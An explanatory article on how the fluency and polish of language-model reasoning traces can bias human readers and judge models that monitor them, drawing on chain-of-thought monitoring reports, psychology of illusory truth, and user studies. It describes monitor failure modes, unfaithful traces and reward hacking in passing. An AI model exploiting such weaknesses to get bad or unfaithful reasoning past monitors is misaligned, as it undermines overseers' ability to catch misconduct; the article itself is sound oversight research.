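# How the fluency of a reasoning trace biases human and automated monitors

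## What does a monitor judge when it reads a reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives its final answer. The model typically restates the problem, splits it into steps, tries out approaches and corrects some of its own errors, which often leads to better answers. Because the trace is in ordinary language, people and other models can also read it to decide whether to trust the answer, or the model that gave it. But a trace can look clear, orderly and thorough and still be wrong, or have little to do with how the model reached its answer. If polish or length makes readers trust a trace too much, safeguards that depend on reading traces are weaker than they look.

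A monitor here is any person or model that reads a trace to judge the answer or the model's conduct. A judge model is a language model that scores or accepts another model's output. Some monitors grade answers, as when a student reads the working before copying down the result, or a judge model reads two solutions and picks one. Others supply a training signal. In process supervision, a grader scores the steps as well as the result, and training then favours the kind of steps that scored well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this method may improve safety but may also make traces less useful for oversight. Monitors also watch for misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read the traces of OpenAI's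 o3-mini as it worked on programming tasks. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its objective instead of doing the task as intended, and they found that reading the trace could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

By late 2026, trace reading is a routine safeguard, though seldom the only one. Language models now commonly review an AI agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories", traces included, for the company's internal work with Astra and similar models, and a parallel system for all external use in which Astra operates tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier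 model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the internal system: probes of the model's internal activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Monitorability is the extent to which monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call it a core pillar of the company's safety cases, its evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. They expect monitorability to decline as models grow more capable, at least where it depends on traces. OpenAI already reports a drop from GPT‑5.6 Sol to Astra, and Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

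People at the end of such a chain see only a small part of the traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review. A trace that the first model wrongly clears may therefore never reach a human reader.

### Four ways for a trace to fail

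"Is this good reasoning?" can mean several things. Suppose a model is asked how much change Mara gets from a £20 note after buying four pens at £3 each. The right answer is £8. The four invented traces below each have one defect. We assume that traces A, B and C record what the model really did.

| Trace | Text | Answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four pens at £3 come to £12. | £12 | The answer. The model stopped one step early. |
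| B | Four pens at £3 come to £14. £20 minus £14 is £8. | £8 | The steps. Two slips cancel out. |
| C | The shop takes £1 off each pen and adds £1 tax, so a pen still costs £3. Four come to £12. £20 minus £12 is £8. | £8 | The support. The question mentions no discount or tax. |
| D | Four pens at £3 come to £12. £20 minus £12 is £8. | £8 | The account. A note in the prompt gave the answer as £8, and the model copied it. |

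Trace A lacks only answer correctness, since its multiplication is right and its price comes from the question. Trace B lacks step validity, the degree to which each step follows from the ones before it. Trace C lacks groundedness, or support for its claims in the question, in the sources or in actions that the model really took. Trace D lacks faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what drove the model to its answer. If the note in the prompt had given £9, the model would have answered £9 and written a different calculation to match. But a model that got its answer by doing the arithmetic could have produced the same text as Trace D.

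A monitor needs different information to check each of these. It needs an answer key or its own solution to check the answer. It can check the steps from the trace alone, given patience and skill, but it must also look at the question, the sources or the log of actions to check groundedness. Faithfulness is harder to check because the evidence lies in the model's behaviour or its internal workings. Researchers usually test for it by changing the prompt or the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

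A reader first sees a trace's plausibility, or how convincing it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They take both terms from earlier writers, and later work relies on their contrast. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge acts on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, restates the point for current models, noting that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output.

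Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from this that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and that human ratings therefore measure plausibility. This is a sound rule for evaluating explanations, but it slightly understates what readers can notice. Someone who read trace B without knowing how it was produced would have reason to suspect that the model got its £8 some other way, because the stated steps do not lead to that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a real pattern of this kind. A model calculating the perimeter of a triangle gives the longest side as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Trace D has no such inconsistency for a reader to notice.

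Barez and colleagues use "faithful" more broadly, for a trace that is both procedurally correct and accurately reflects the model's decision process. By that definition, traces B and D are both unfaithful. The narrower sense is more useful for studying monitors, because a reader who catches every arithmetic slip may still be unable to detect a copied answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies what it explains and we will probably never find a strictly faithful one.

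A monitor can misjudge even a faithful trace. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, planted misleading cues in multiple-choice questions and separately measured whether the model's trace acknowledged using the cue and whether a judge model flagged the misbehaviour. In one case, the trace stated openly that the model was relying on a planted piece of metadata, but the monitor accepted this as reasonable use of the information. Fluency bias, if it exists, is likewise an error in how the monitor judges a trace.

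### Testing for fluency bias

Fluency bias is the change in a monitor's verdict that style alone causes, when content and faithfulness stay the same. Style means those features of wording, order, formatting and length that a writer can alter without altering the content. This is a claim about cause and effect, and a simple experiment can test it. Take trace B, with its two slips. Write a rough version in clumsy sentences with no layout, and a polished version in clean sentences with numbered steps. Both must make the same claims, contain the same slips and end in the same answer. Show each version to a randomly chosen half of the monitors, or to the same judge model in separate sessions, and repeat this over many traces. The bias is then a difference between two acceptance rates:

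fluency bias = P(accept | polished) − P(accept | rough)

The main difficulty is rewriting a trace without changing its claims. An editor who smooths the prose of trace B may correct "£14" without thinking about it, and the polished version then deserves its higher rating. Deleting "I am not sure about this step" makes a trace read better, but it also removes a claim about confidence. Experimenters therefore have to compare the two versions claim by claim before they compare the verdicts. Although the rewritten text is no longer the model's own, it is as faithful as the original if its claims are unchanged, because they match what drove the answer to the same extent.

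If monitors give higher ratings to polished traces in a sample left as models wrote them, that correlation does not show bias. Good reasoning may read better, for instance because a model that can solve the problem has less cause to backtrack. Suppose that 80 of 100 polished traces are sound, but only 50 of 100 rough ones are. A monitor that makes no mistakes will accept 80 polished traces and 50 rough ones, a gap of 30 percentage points with no fluency bias. A lack of correlation does not rule out bias either. If weak reasoning tends to be more polished, a biased monitor's ratings may show no correlation with polish, because the bias and the real difference in quality cancel out.

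Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that explains its outputs by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the system at the right times and do better at their task, although the highlighting reflects nothing about how the system decided. A monitor that relies on fluency could do well in the same way, as long as fluency correlates with correctness. Fluency bias therefore reduces accuracy only when that correlation fails, as it can when a model writes equally smooth prose whether or not it has solved the problem.

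"Fluent" also covers several features that may affect a monitor differently. Psychologists use "processing fluency" to mean how easy a text feels to take in. For a judge model, the nearest measurable counterpart is how predictable the text is to the model. Familiar wording and correct grammar should raise both. Coherence, the way sentences connect, is harder to treat as pure style, because inserting "therefore" between two sentences asserts that the second follows from the first. Formatting such as headings and numbered steps can make a trace look organised without changing its wording.

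Length and polish may not push a monitor's verdict in the same direction. A long trace may seem more plausible because it suggests effort and care, but it is also more tiring to read. Yang and colleagues warn that long, elaborate traces could deceive monitors, yet in their own experiments the monitor missed fewer cases of misbehaviour when self-explanations were longer. Longer explanations usually hold more content, including more for a monitor to catch, so this result does not isolate the effect of style.

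### Telling leniency from confusion

Suppose the rough-versus-polished experiment shows that monitors accept more of the polished traces. They may have become readier to say yes to everything, or they may have become worse at telling good traces from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It starts from two numbers. The hit rate is the share of good items that the monitor accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad items (wrong answers or unfaithful traces, depending on the task) that it passes. The function z converts each rate into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then:

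sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

criterion: c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false acceptance rate)] / 2

Sensitivity rises as the monitor gets better at separating good items from bad ones, and it is zero for a monitor that guesses. The criterion is zero when the monitor favors neither verdict, negative when it is lenient and positive when it is strict. The formulas assume, as an approximation, that the monitor's impressions of good and bad items follow two normal curves of equal spread. The invented figures below show a monitor's verdicts on rough traces, then two possible effects of polishing those traces.

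| Version of the traces | Good traces accepted | Bad traces accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Polished, monitor more lenient | 84% | 50% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
| Polished, monitor more confused | 69% | 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 |

In both polished cases, the false acceptance rate rises from 31% to 50%. With equal numbers of good and bad traces, overall accuracy in the lenient case falls only from 69% to 67%, so a study that reported accuracy alone would barely show the large increase in accepted bad traces. A stricter threshold would return the lenient monitor to its old error rates. No threshold could do this for the confused monitor, because it has become worse at telling good traces from bad.

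Research on monitors often uses other scores, which can blur this distinction. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, multiplies the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches by the share of good conduct that it leaves alone. In the example, this product falls from 0.48 for the rough traces to 0.42 for the lenient case, which could be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity even though sensitivity has not changed. Yang and colleagues score missed misbehaviour and false alarms separately, and report a false-alarm score of 54.7% for traces from the model Qwen3-14B. But they calculate each score by multiplying two overall rates. For false alarms, these are how often the monitor flags anything and how often the model resists the cue. The result equals the true share of false alarms only if flagging is independent of misbehaviour, so a monitor that flagged exactly the right cases would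 still get a false-alarm score above zero.

A monitor's criterion for flagging a trace is partly a practical choice. AISI revised a cheating monitor several times to reduce false positives and checked it against cheating that staff had identified by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. Unless such revisions also make a monitor better at telling bad items from good ones, reducing false alarms means passing more bad items. If polished writing makes the monitor more lenient, it would pass even more.

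## Why does text that is easy to read seem true to people?

Psychologists have studied something close to fluency bias since the 1970s, mostly by asking people whether single sentences are true. In a typical experiment, the researcher makes a sentence easier to take in without adding any evidence for it, then measures whether people believe it more. The oldest and most reliable way to do this is to show people the sentence twice.

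### Repetition

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how confident they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true. Few college students would have known which were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the same effect, quotes one of the false ones: "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". People gave ratings three times, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time, and people grew more confident in these, whether they were true or false. Ratings of the statements that were not repeated stayed the same. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

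In *The truth about the truth*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) define the effect in two slightly different ways. One is the rise in a statement's rating between the first encounter and the second. The other is the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements in the same session, which is closer to the polished-versus-rough comparison described earlier. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations by the first definition and about 0.5 by the second.

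*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. This much larger meta-analysis gives a somewhat lower estimate of the effect, 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for small studies with null results that seemed to be missing from the literature. If ratings of repeated and new statements follow normal curves of equal spread, a randomly chosen repeated statement would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

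Most of the 182 studies had no preregistered plan, which leaves room for selective reporting. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, avoided this problem by submitting their hypotheses and analysis plan for review before they collected data. Across 567 people, the average truth rating was 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The effect appeared immediately and after a day, a week and a month, though it shrank as the delay grew.

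The effect varies a lot around this average. Ye and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.41 for ordinary statements such as trivia but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because people are warier of headlines. They found no reliable difference between true and false statements, or between word-for-word repetition and repetition of the gist in new words, although only 16 of their 366 effect sizes came from gist repetition. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising with more repetition, though the second encounter added more than any later one. Reasoning traces often state a result, check it and state it again, so a reader may meet the same claim several times before reaching the answer.

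### Changing the look or the wording

Repetition makes a sentence easier to read, but people may also remember the sentence or think they have heard it from someone else. To isolate the effect of ease, researchers have to vary it in some other way. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists print contrast, fonts, handwriting, sound quality and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. These all affect perceptual fluency, the ease of making out the words. *Fluency, prediction and motivation*, a paper on aesthetic judgement, distinguishes this from conceptual fluency, the ease of working out what the words mean.

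In the classic experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colours that stood out well, such as blue and red, and others in paler colours, such as yellow and light blue. Participants judged the pale statements true at chance level and the vivid ones true significantly more often. Because nobody had seen the statements before, Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading alone can make a statement seem true.

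That conclusion now looks doubtful. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies, one preregistered, in which contrast had no effect on truth judgements. People did read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast had made reading easier as intended. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, they concluded that the effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought. The effect of contrast, which is the cleanest test of ease by itself, is therefore not well supported, unlike the effect of repetition.

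Changes of wording are closer to what an editor might do to a trace, and here too the results are mixed. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly*, compared rhyming sayings with versions that meant the same but did not rhyme. People thought "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" was more accurate than the same saying with "unmasks" at the end. Framing also matters, as people are more likely to accept that 20% of marriages end in divorce within ten years than that 80% last ten years or longer. But in a doctoral thesis, Henderson tried twice to reproduce a reported finding that concrete wording makes statements seem truer than abstract wording does, and neither experiment showed an effect large enough to be of interest.

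Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) found that a related photograph can make people more likely to believe a claim, even when it provides no evidence. For example, people more readily believed that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw a photograph of macadamia nuts beside the claim. The effect appeared when each person judged some claims with photographs and some without, but disappeared when each person saw only one kind. This suggests that people respond to text that is easier than they expected, rather than to all easy text. If the same is true of traces, a monitor that switches between rough and polished ones would be more biased than a monitor that sees only polished ones. However, Aktepe and Heck tested for an effect of unexpected ease using sudden changes in print contrast, and did not find one.

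### Three explanations

The most widely held explanation is that people mistake ease for truth. They notice that a sentence is easy to read, but not why. Schwarz (2018) argues that people treat this feeling of ease as information, and that the same incidental ease can make something seem both beautiful and true. A second explanation is that readers who recognise a repeated claim, or have a vague sense of having heard it somewhere, take this familiarity as a sign that other people believe it. Repetition can also change what people think they used to know. *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) reports four preregistered experiments, with 773 participants in total, in which people were more likely to say they had known a fact before the study if the experimenters had shown it to them earlier.

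The third explanation is Unkelbach and Rom's (2017) referential theory. A statement such as "Osorno is in Chile" calls up whatever the reader remembers about Osorno and about Chile. The statement seems true if these memories exist and fit together. Reading the statement once strengthens the link between them, so they fit together better the next time. Coherent memories also make the statement easier to process, so the theory is consistent with most of the evidence for the fluency account.

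The theories make different predictions about what happens when ease changes but memory does not. Vivid print, for example, makes a statement easier to read but does not link Osorno with Chile in the reader's memory. If Aktepe and Heck are right that contrast has little effect, that favours memory over ease as the main cause. So does Udry and Barber's finding, described by Ye and colleagues, that repeating the same elements does not make a statement more believable if the repetitions connect them in inconsistent ways. But the accounts are compatible, and several processes may contribute to the same judgement.

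Unkelbach (2007) provided some of the best evidence that people learn from experience whether ease of reading signals truth or falsehood. He gave participants statements that were easy to judge, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and told them after each one whether they were right. The true statements always appeared in low-contrast colours and the false ones in high-contrast colours, so ease of reading became a sign of falsehood. When participants later judged new statements, they believed the high-contrast ones less, reversing the usual effect. Learning that certain colours meant "false" cannot be the whole explanation, because in a further experiment participants trained with colours also distrusted statements that were easy to read because they had seen them before.

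### When it makes sense to trust ease

If people learn to associate ease with truth, they may have good reason to. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) defended the habit on the grounds that most of the statements people meet are true. There is usually one correct answer to a question and many wrong ones, so the correct answer is the one that people hear again and again. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what this requires:

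odds of truth, given ease = prior odds of truth × P(easy | true) / P(easy | false)

Ease is evidence of truth whenever the last ratio is greater than 1. Suppose a person has already heard 60 out of 100 true statements and 30 out of 100 false ones, so the ratio is 2. A statement that feels familiar is true 67% of the time (60 out of 90), and one that feels new is true only 36% of the time (40 out of 110). Someone who knows nothing else about the subject therefore has good reason to trust the familiar statements.

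In a laboratory, the experimenter repeats as many false statements as true ones, so repetition no longer indicates that a statement is true. People still rely on it and misjudge statements in the experiment, but this does not show that the habit is irrational.

Ease can also reflect the quality of an argument more directly. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent, valid argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. A reader who stumbles over trace B, where four pens at £3 each come to £14, is stumbling over a real error, so a monitor should not ignore difficulty altogether.

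### Does it help to know better?

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made statements more believable even when participants knew they were false. The researchers used published norms to choose statements that most people would know to be true or false, and tested each participant's knowledge after the experiment. Participants sometimes failed to use what they knew, whereas psychologists had long assumed that people rely on fluency only when they do not know the answer.

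How knowledge and fluency interact matters for monitors because it affects whether fluency makes people more lenient or worse at telling true from false. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) compares two models from Fazio and colleagues. Both use three probabilities. K is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge and answers correctly. F is the chance that the person relies on the feeling that repetition creates and says "true". G is the chance of saying "true" when guessing. The models differ in whether retrieving knowledge or relying on that feeling comes first.

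In the knowledge-first model, a person turns to fluency only if knowledge fails:

P(say "true" | true statement) = K + (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

P(say "true" | false statement) = (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

In the fluency-first model, a person consults knowledge only if fluency has not already settled the matter:

P(say "true" | true statement) = F + (1 − F)[K + (1 − K)G]

P(say "true" | false statement) = F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

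In the invented example below, K is 0.4, G is 0.5, and F is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones.

| Statements | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, either model | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Repeated, knowledge first | 76% | 36% | 40 points |
| Repeated, fluency first | 76% | 44% | 32 points |

The gap plays the part that sensitivity played earlier: repetition leaves it unchanged if knowledge comes first, and narrows it if fluency does.

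Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments to decide between the models. They told participants that either most or few of the statements were true, to see whether this changed only the guessing, as the models predict. In the third and strongest experiment, with 240 people, the fluency-first model fitted well and the original knowledge-first model did not. But a version of the knowledge-first model that allowed people to know more about the true statements than the false ones could not be ruled out. Telling people how many statements were true also changed F, which should not have happened if F measured only fluency. Schmidt and Heck therefore give only cautious support to the view that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false.

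*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) instead supports the knowledge-first model. In its first experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obviously implausible falsehoods. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on the true statements, 0.25 on the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on the implausible ones, a pattern that the fluency-first model did not explain but the knowledge-first model did. In the second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. A helpful hint made them far better at telling true from false, but did not reduce the effect of repetition.

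Leniency and loss of sensitivity could both contribute to the effect. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* uses response times as well as answers, and models each judgement as a build-up of evidence that continues until the person decides. It attributes the effect to easier reading, a bias towards "true" and a faster build-up of evidence for truth. It is still unclear whether people use knowledge or fluency first, but repetition made even the implausible falsehoods seem slightly more true. An expert reading a trace should be less susceptible to the effect than a novice, though probably not immune.

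### From statements to explanations

A reasoning trace is more like an explanation than a trivia statement, and people judge explanations by more than how easy they are to read. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) described psychological findings to people and gave them either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some explanations also included a remark about the brain that explained nothing. People without expertise found explanations more satisfying with the remark, especially the bad ones. This narrowed the gap between their ratings of good and bad explanations, as a loss of sensitivity would in a monitor. The remark did not make the explanations more satisfying to neuroscience experts.

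Fluency can't easily explain this, since a technical remark about the brain makes an explanation harder to read. Perhaps people took the remark as a sign of expertise, or felt that an account of the brain must go deeper than one of behaviour. The remark also made the explanations longer. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that length and neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying. A long trace full of technical detail could gain credibility in the same way without being easy to read.

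Needless difficulty can count against a writer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced ordinary words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms, and readers were less willing to admit the applicants. Readers also thought less of the writer of a passage by Descartes when they read the more complicated of two translations, and less of writers whose text appeared in an awkward font. But they did not hold faint print against a writer when the printer was obviously low on toner. People can apparently discount difficulty if they can see that it has an irrelevant cause, but smooth prose gives them no such hint about why it is easy to read.

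If ease makes people less critical, difficulty might make them more careful. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) reported this effect in *Overcoming Intuition*. They gave 40 students three problems that invite a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball; many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Of the students who read the problems in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small, grey italics.

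The result became well known, but when Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, they found no effect on the number of correct answers. They also checked whether the font helped people of higher or lower ability, or worked better in some settings than others, and found no benefit. The hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly but did not improve their reasoning. There is therefore little reason to expect an ugly layout to make a human monitor more careful.

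Evidence for the effect of repetition, the best supported of these findings, comes mostly from short statements. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies use sets of trivia. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, 309 of the 366 effect sizes come from trivia and similar statements, and only 12 from claims such as opinions and advertising. A reader who does not know whether Osorno is in Chile can judge the statement only by how easy it is to read, but a reader of a long argument can check whether each step follows from the last. Checking might protect the reader against a fluent but faulty trace. It takes effort, though, and a reader who tires of it halfway through may rely on how easily the argument reads.

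## Do people overrate reasoning traces that read well?

In the experiments closest to a monitor's job, people see a question, a model's answer and some account of how the model got there, then judge the answer, the reasoning or their own work. Most of these experiments compare whole formats, such as a raw trace and a summary of it, which differ in length and content as well as polish. The results also depend a good deal on what the researchers asked, because a reader can find a trace tiresome and still believe its answer.

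### More trust, no better performance

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's final answers. Another saw the full reasoning trace before each answer, and a third saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the chatbot got five of the ten right, which meant that anyone who copied all its answers would score five.

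| Average for each group | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Enjoyment, from −3 to +3 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 43.9 | 45.2 | 45.6 |

Both kinds of reasoning made people trust the AI slightly more, but neither helped them solve more problems. The full-trace group did worse than the others, but its members thought they had solved about eight problems, like everyone else, so they overestimated their scores by 2.44 problems on average, compared with 1.74 in the answer-only group. The reasoning also didn't help people tell which of their answers were right. In every group, people were only about five or six points out of 100 more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

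Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the reason why traces inflate people's view of their own performance. They used mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate variable and a remainder. The two candidates were trust and enjoyment, meaning how interesting and exciting people found the chatbot. Traces raised both, but when the analysis included both together, only enjoyment predicted overestimation. The size of that path is the effect of traces on enjoyment multiplied by the effect of enjoyment on overestimation:

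0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

The total effect of full traces on overestimation was about 0.34 standard deviations, so enjoyment accounts for roughly a fifth of it. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as a sign of processing fluency, in which people enjoy a smooth explanation and mistake that enjoyment for understanding. That may be right, but the study did not measure how easy the traces were to read. People also rated their enjoyment after finishing the problems, and those who believed they had done well may have enjoyed the session more for that reason. Trust and enjoyment had a correlation of 0.65, which makes their effects hard to separate.

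The poor scores of the full-trace group are hard to interpret too. GPT-5, which helped the other two groups, shows users only summaries of its reasoning, so the full traces came from a different OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b. The two models did equally well on the ten problems, but they may write differently and make different kinds of mistakes. The groups also differed in a second way, because the full-trace group had to press a button to see the answer once the trace had finished. The researchers meant this to encourage people to think for themselves, which makes the low scores more surprising.

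The comparison between summaries and answers alone has neither problem. It shows that a short account of the reasoning can raise trust without improving performance. However, the study measured people's trust in a chatbot and their estimates of their own scores, not their judgements of whether a trace is faithful.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Extra trust does harm only if it extends to wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow the explanations but mostly could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. About 25 people saw each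 format. The answer appeared alone or with R1's raw trace, another model's summary of the trace, or a justification that a third model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote afterwards. The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
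| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Later justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, raw traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not raise acceptance of wrong ones, so people became more lenient but also better at telling the two apart. For raw traces, then, the figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Only the later justification made people accept more wrong answers, and that four-point increase means little because each rate rests on about 100 judgements. Still, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers in all four formats.

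The same study contains a more worrying pattern. After each problem, people said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the raw trace helpful, and 36% when they did not. From the published rates, one can work out how these judgements divide between right and wrong answers:

| Reader's opinion of the raw trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
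|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 89% | about 84% |
| Not helpful | about 53% | about 22% |

Readers accepted almost any answer when its trace seemed to explain something. This does not prove that a convincing trace caused them to accept the answer, because the readers themselves judged which traces were helpful. A reader who already doubted an answer may have called its trace unhelpful for that reason. But the result fits what *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, calls "adversarial helpfulness", in which an explanation makes a wrong answer look right.

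Results from other experiments are mixed on whether explanations mainly make people more lenient. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers to general knowledge questions, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17.2% of people's own answers were correct. People who saw explanations were also less likely to ask the model a follow-up question, which might have revealed the error.

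*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for LSAT problems. People agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct predictions when they saw its explanation, up from 62.5% when they saw the prediction alone. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong predictions, up from 27.5%. The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement, since readers can check the reasoning in a logic problem more easily than an unfamiliar fact. But it cannot explain all of it, because Fernandes and colleagues used similar logic problems and found no benefit from either traces or summaries.

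### Raw traces and tidy summaries

People clearly prefer to read summaries. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate the reasoning behind answers to simple questions about which events in a person's life overlapped. Each person rated five examples of one type of reasoning, with 25 people per type. The types were raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of these traces in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and short traces that a program built by picking out the relevant facts.

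People rated the raw traces lowest on every question about clarity. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, they gave raw traces 3.46 out of 5, summaries 4.54 and the program's traces 4.84. They also found raw traces more frustrating than summaries (4.58 compared with 2.04 out of 5) and reported that they took more effort. They rated raw traces more mentally demanding than summaries too, but that difference was just short of statistically significant.

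Bhambri and colleagues report that people also found the raw traces least faithful. But the two questions behind this result asked whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it agreed with the given facts, which is closer to step validity and groundedness, as used earlier, than to faithfulness. People rated raw traces 3.34 for agreement with the facts and summaries of the same traces 4.24. A summary may leave out a trace's false starts and so contain fewer claims that contradict the facts. It may also just look more careful. We cannot tell from the ratings how much each explanation contributes.

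Readers can rate a raw trace as unclear and still believe it. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, people trusted full traces as much as summaries and thought the full traces matched the model's answers slightly better. In Palod and colleagues' study, readers of raw traces accepted more answers than readers of summaries did, even though they were less likely to say that the text had helped them. Tidying a trace therefore improves people's opinion of the writing, but these experiments give little reason to expect that people would believe it much more.

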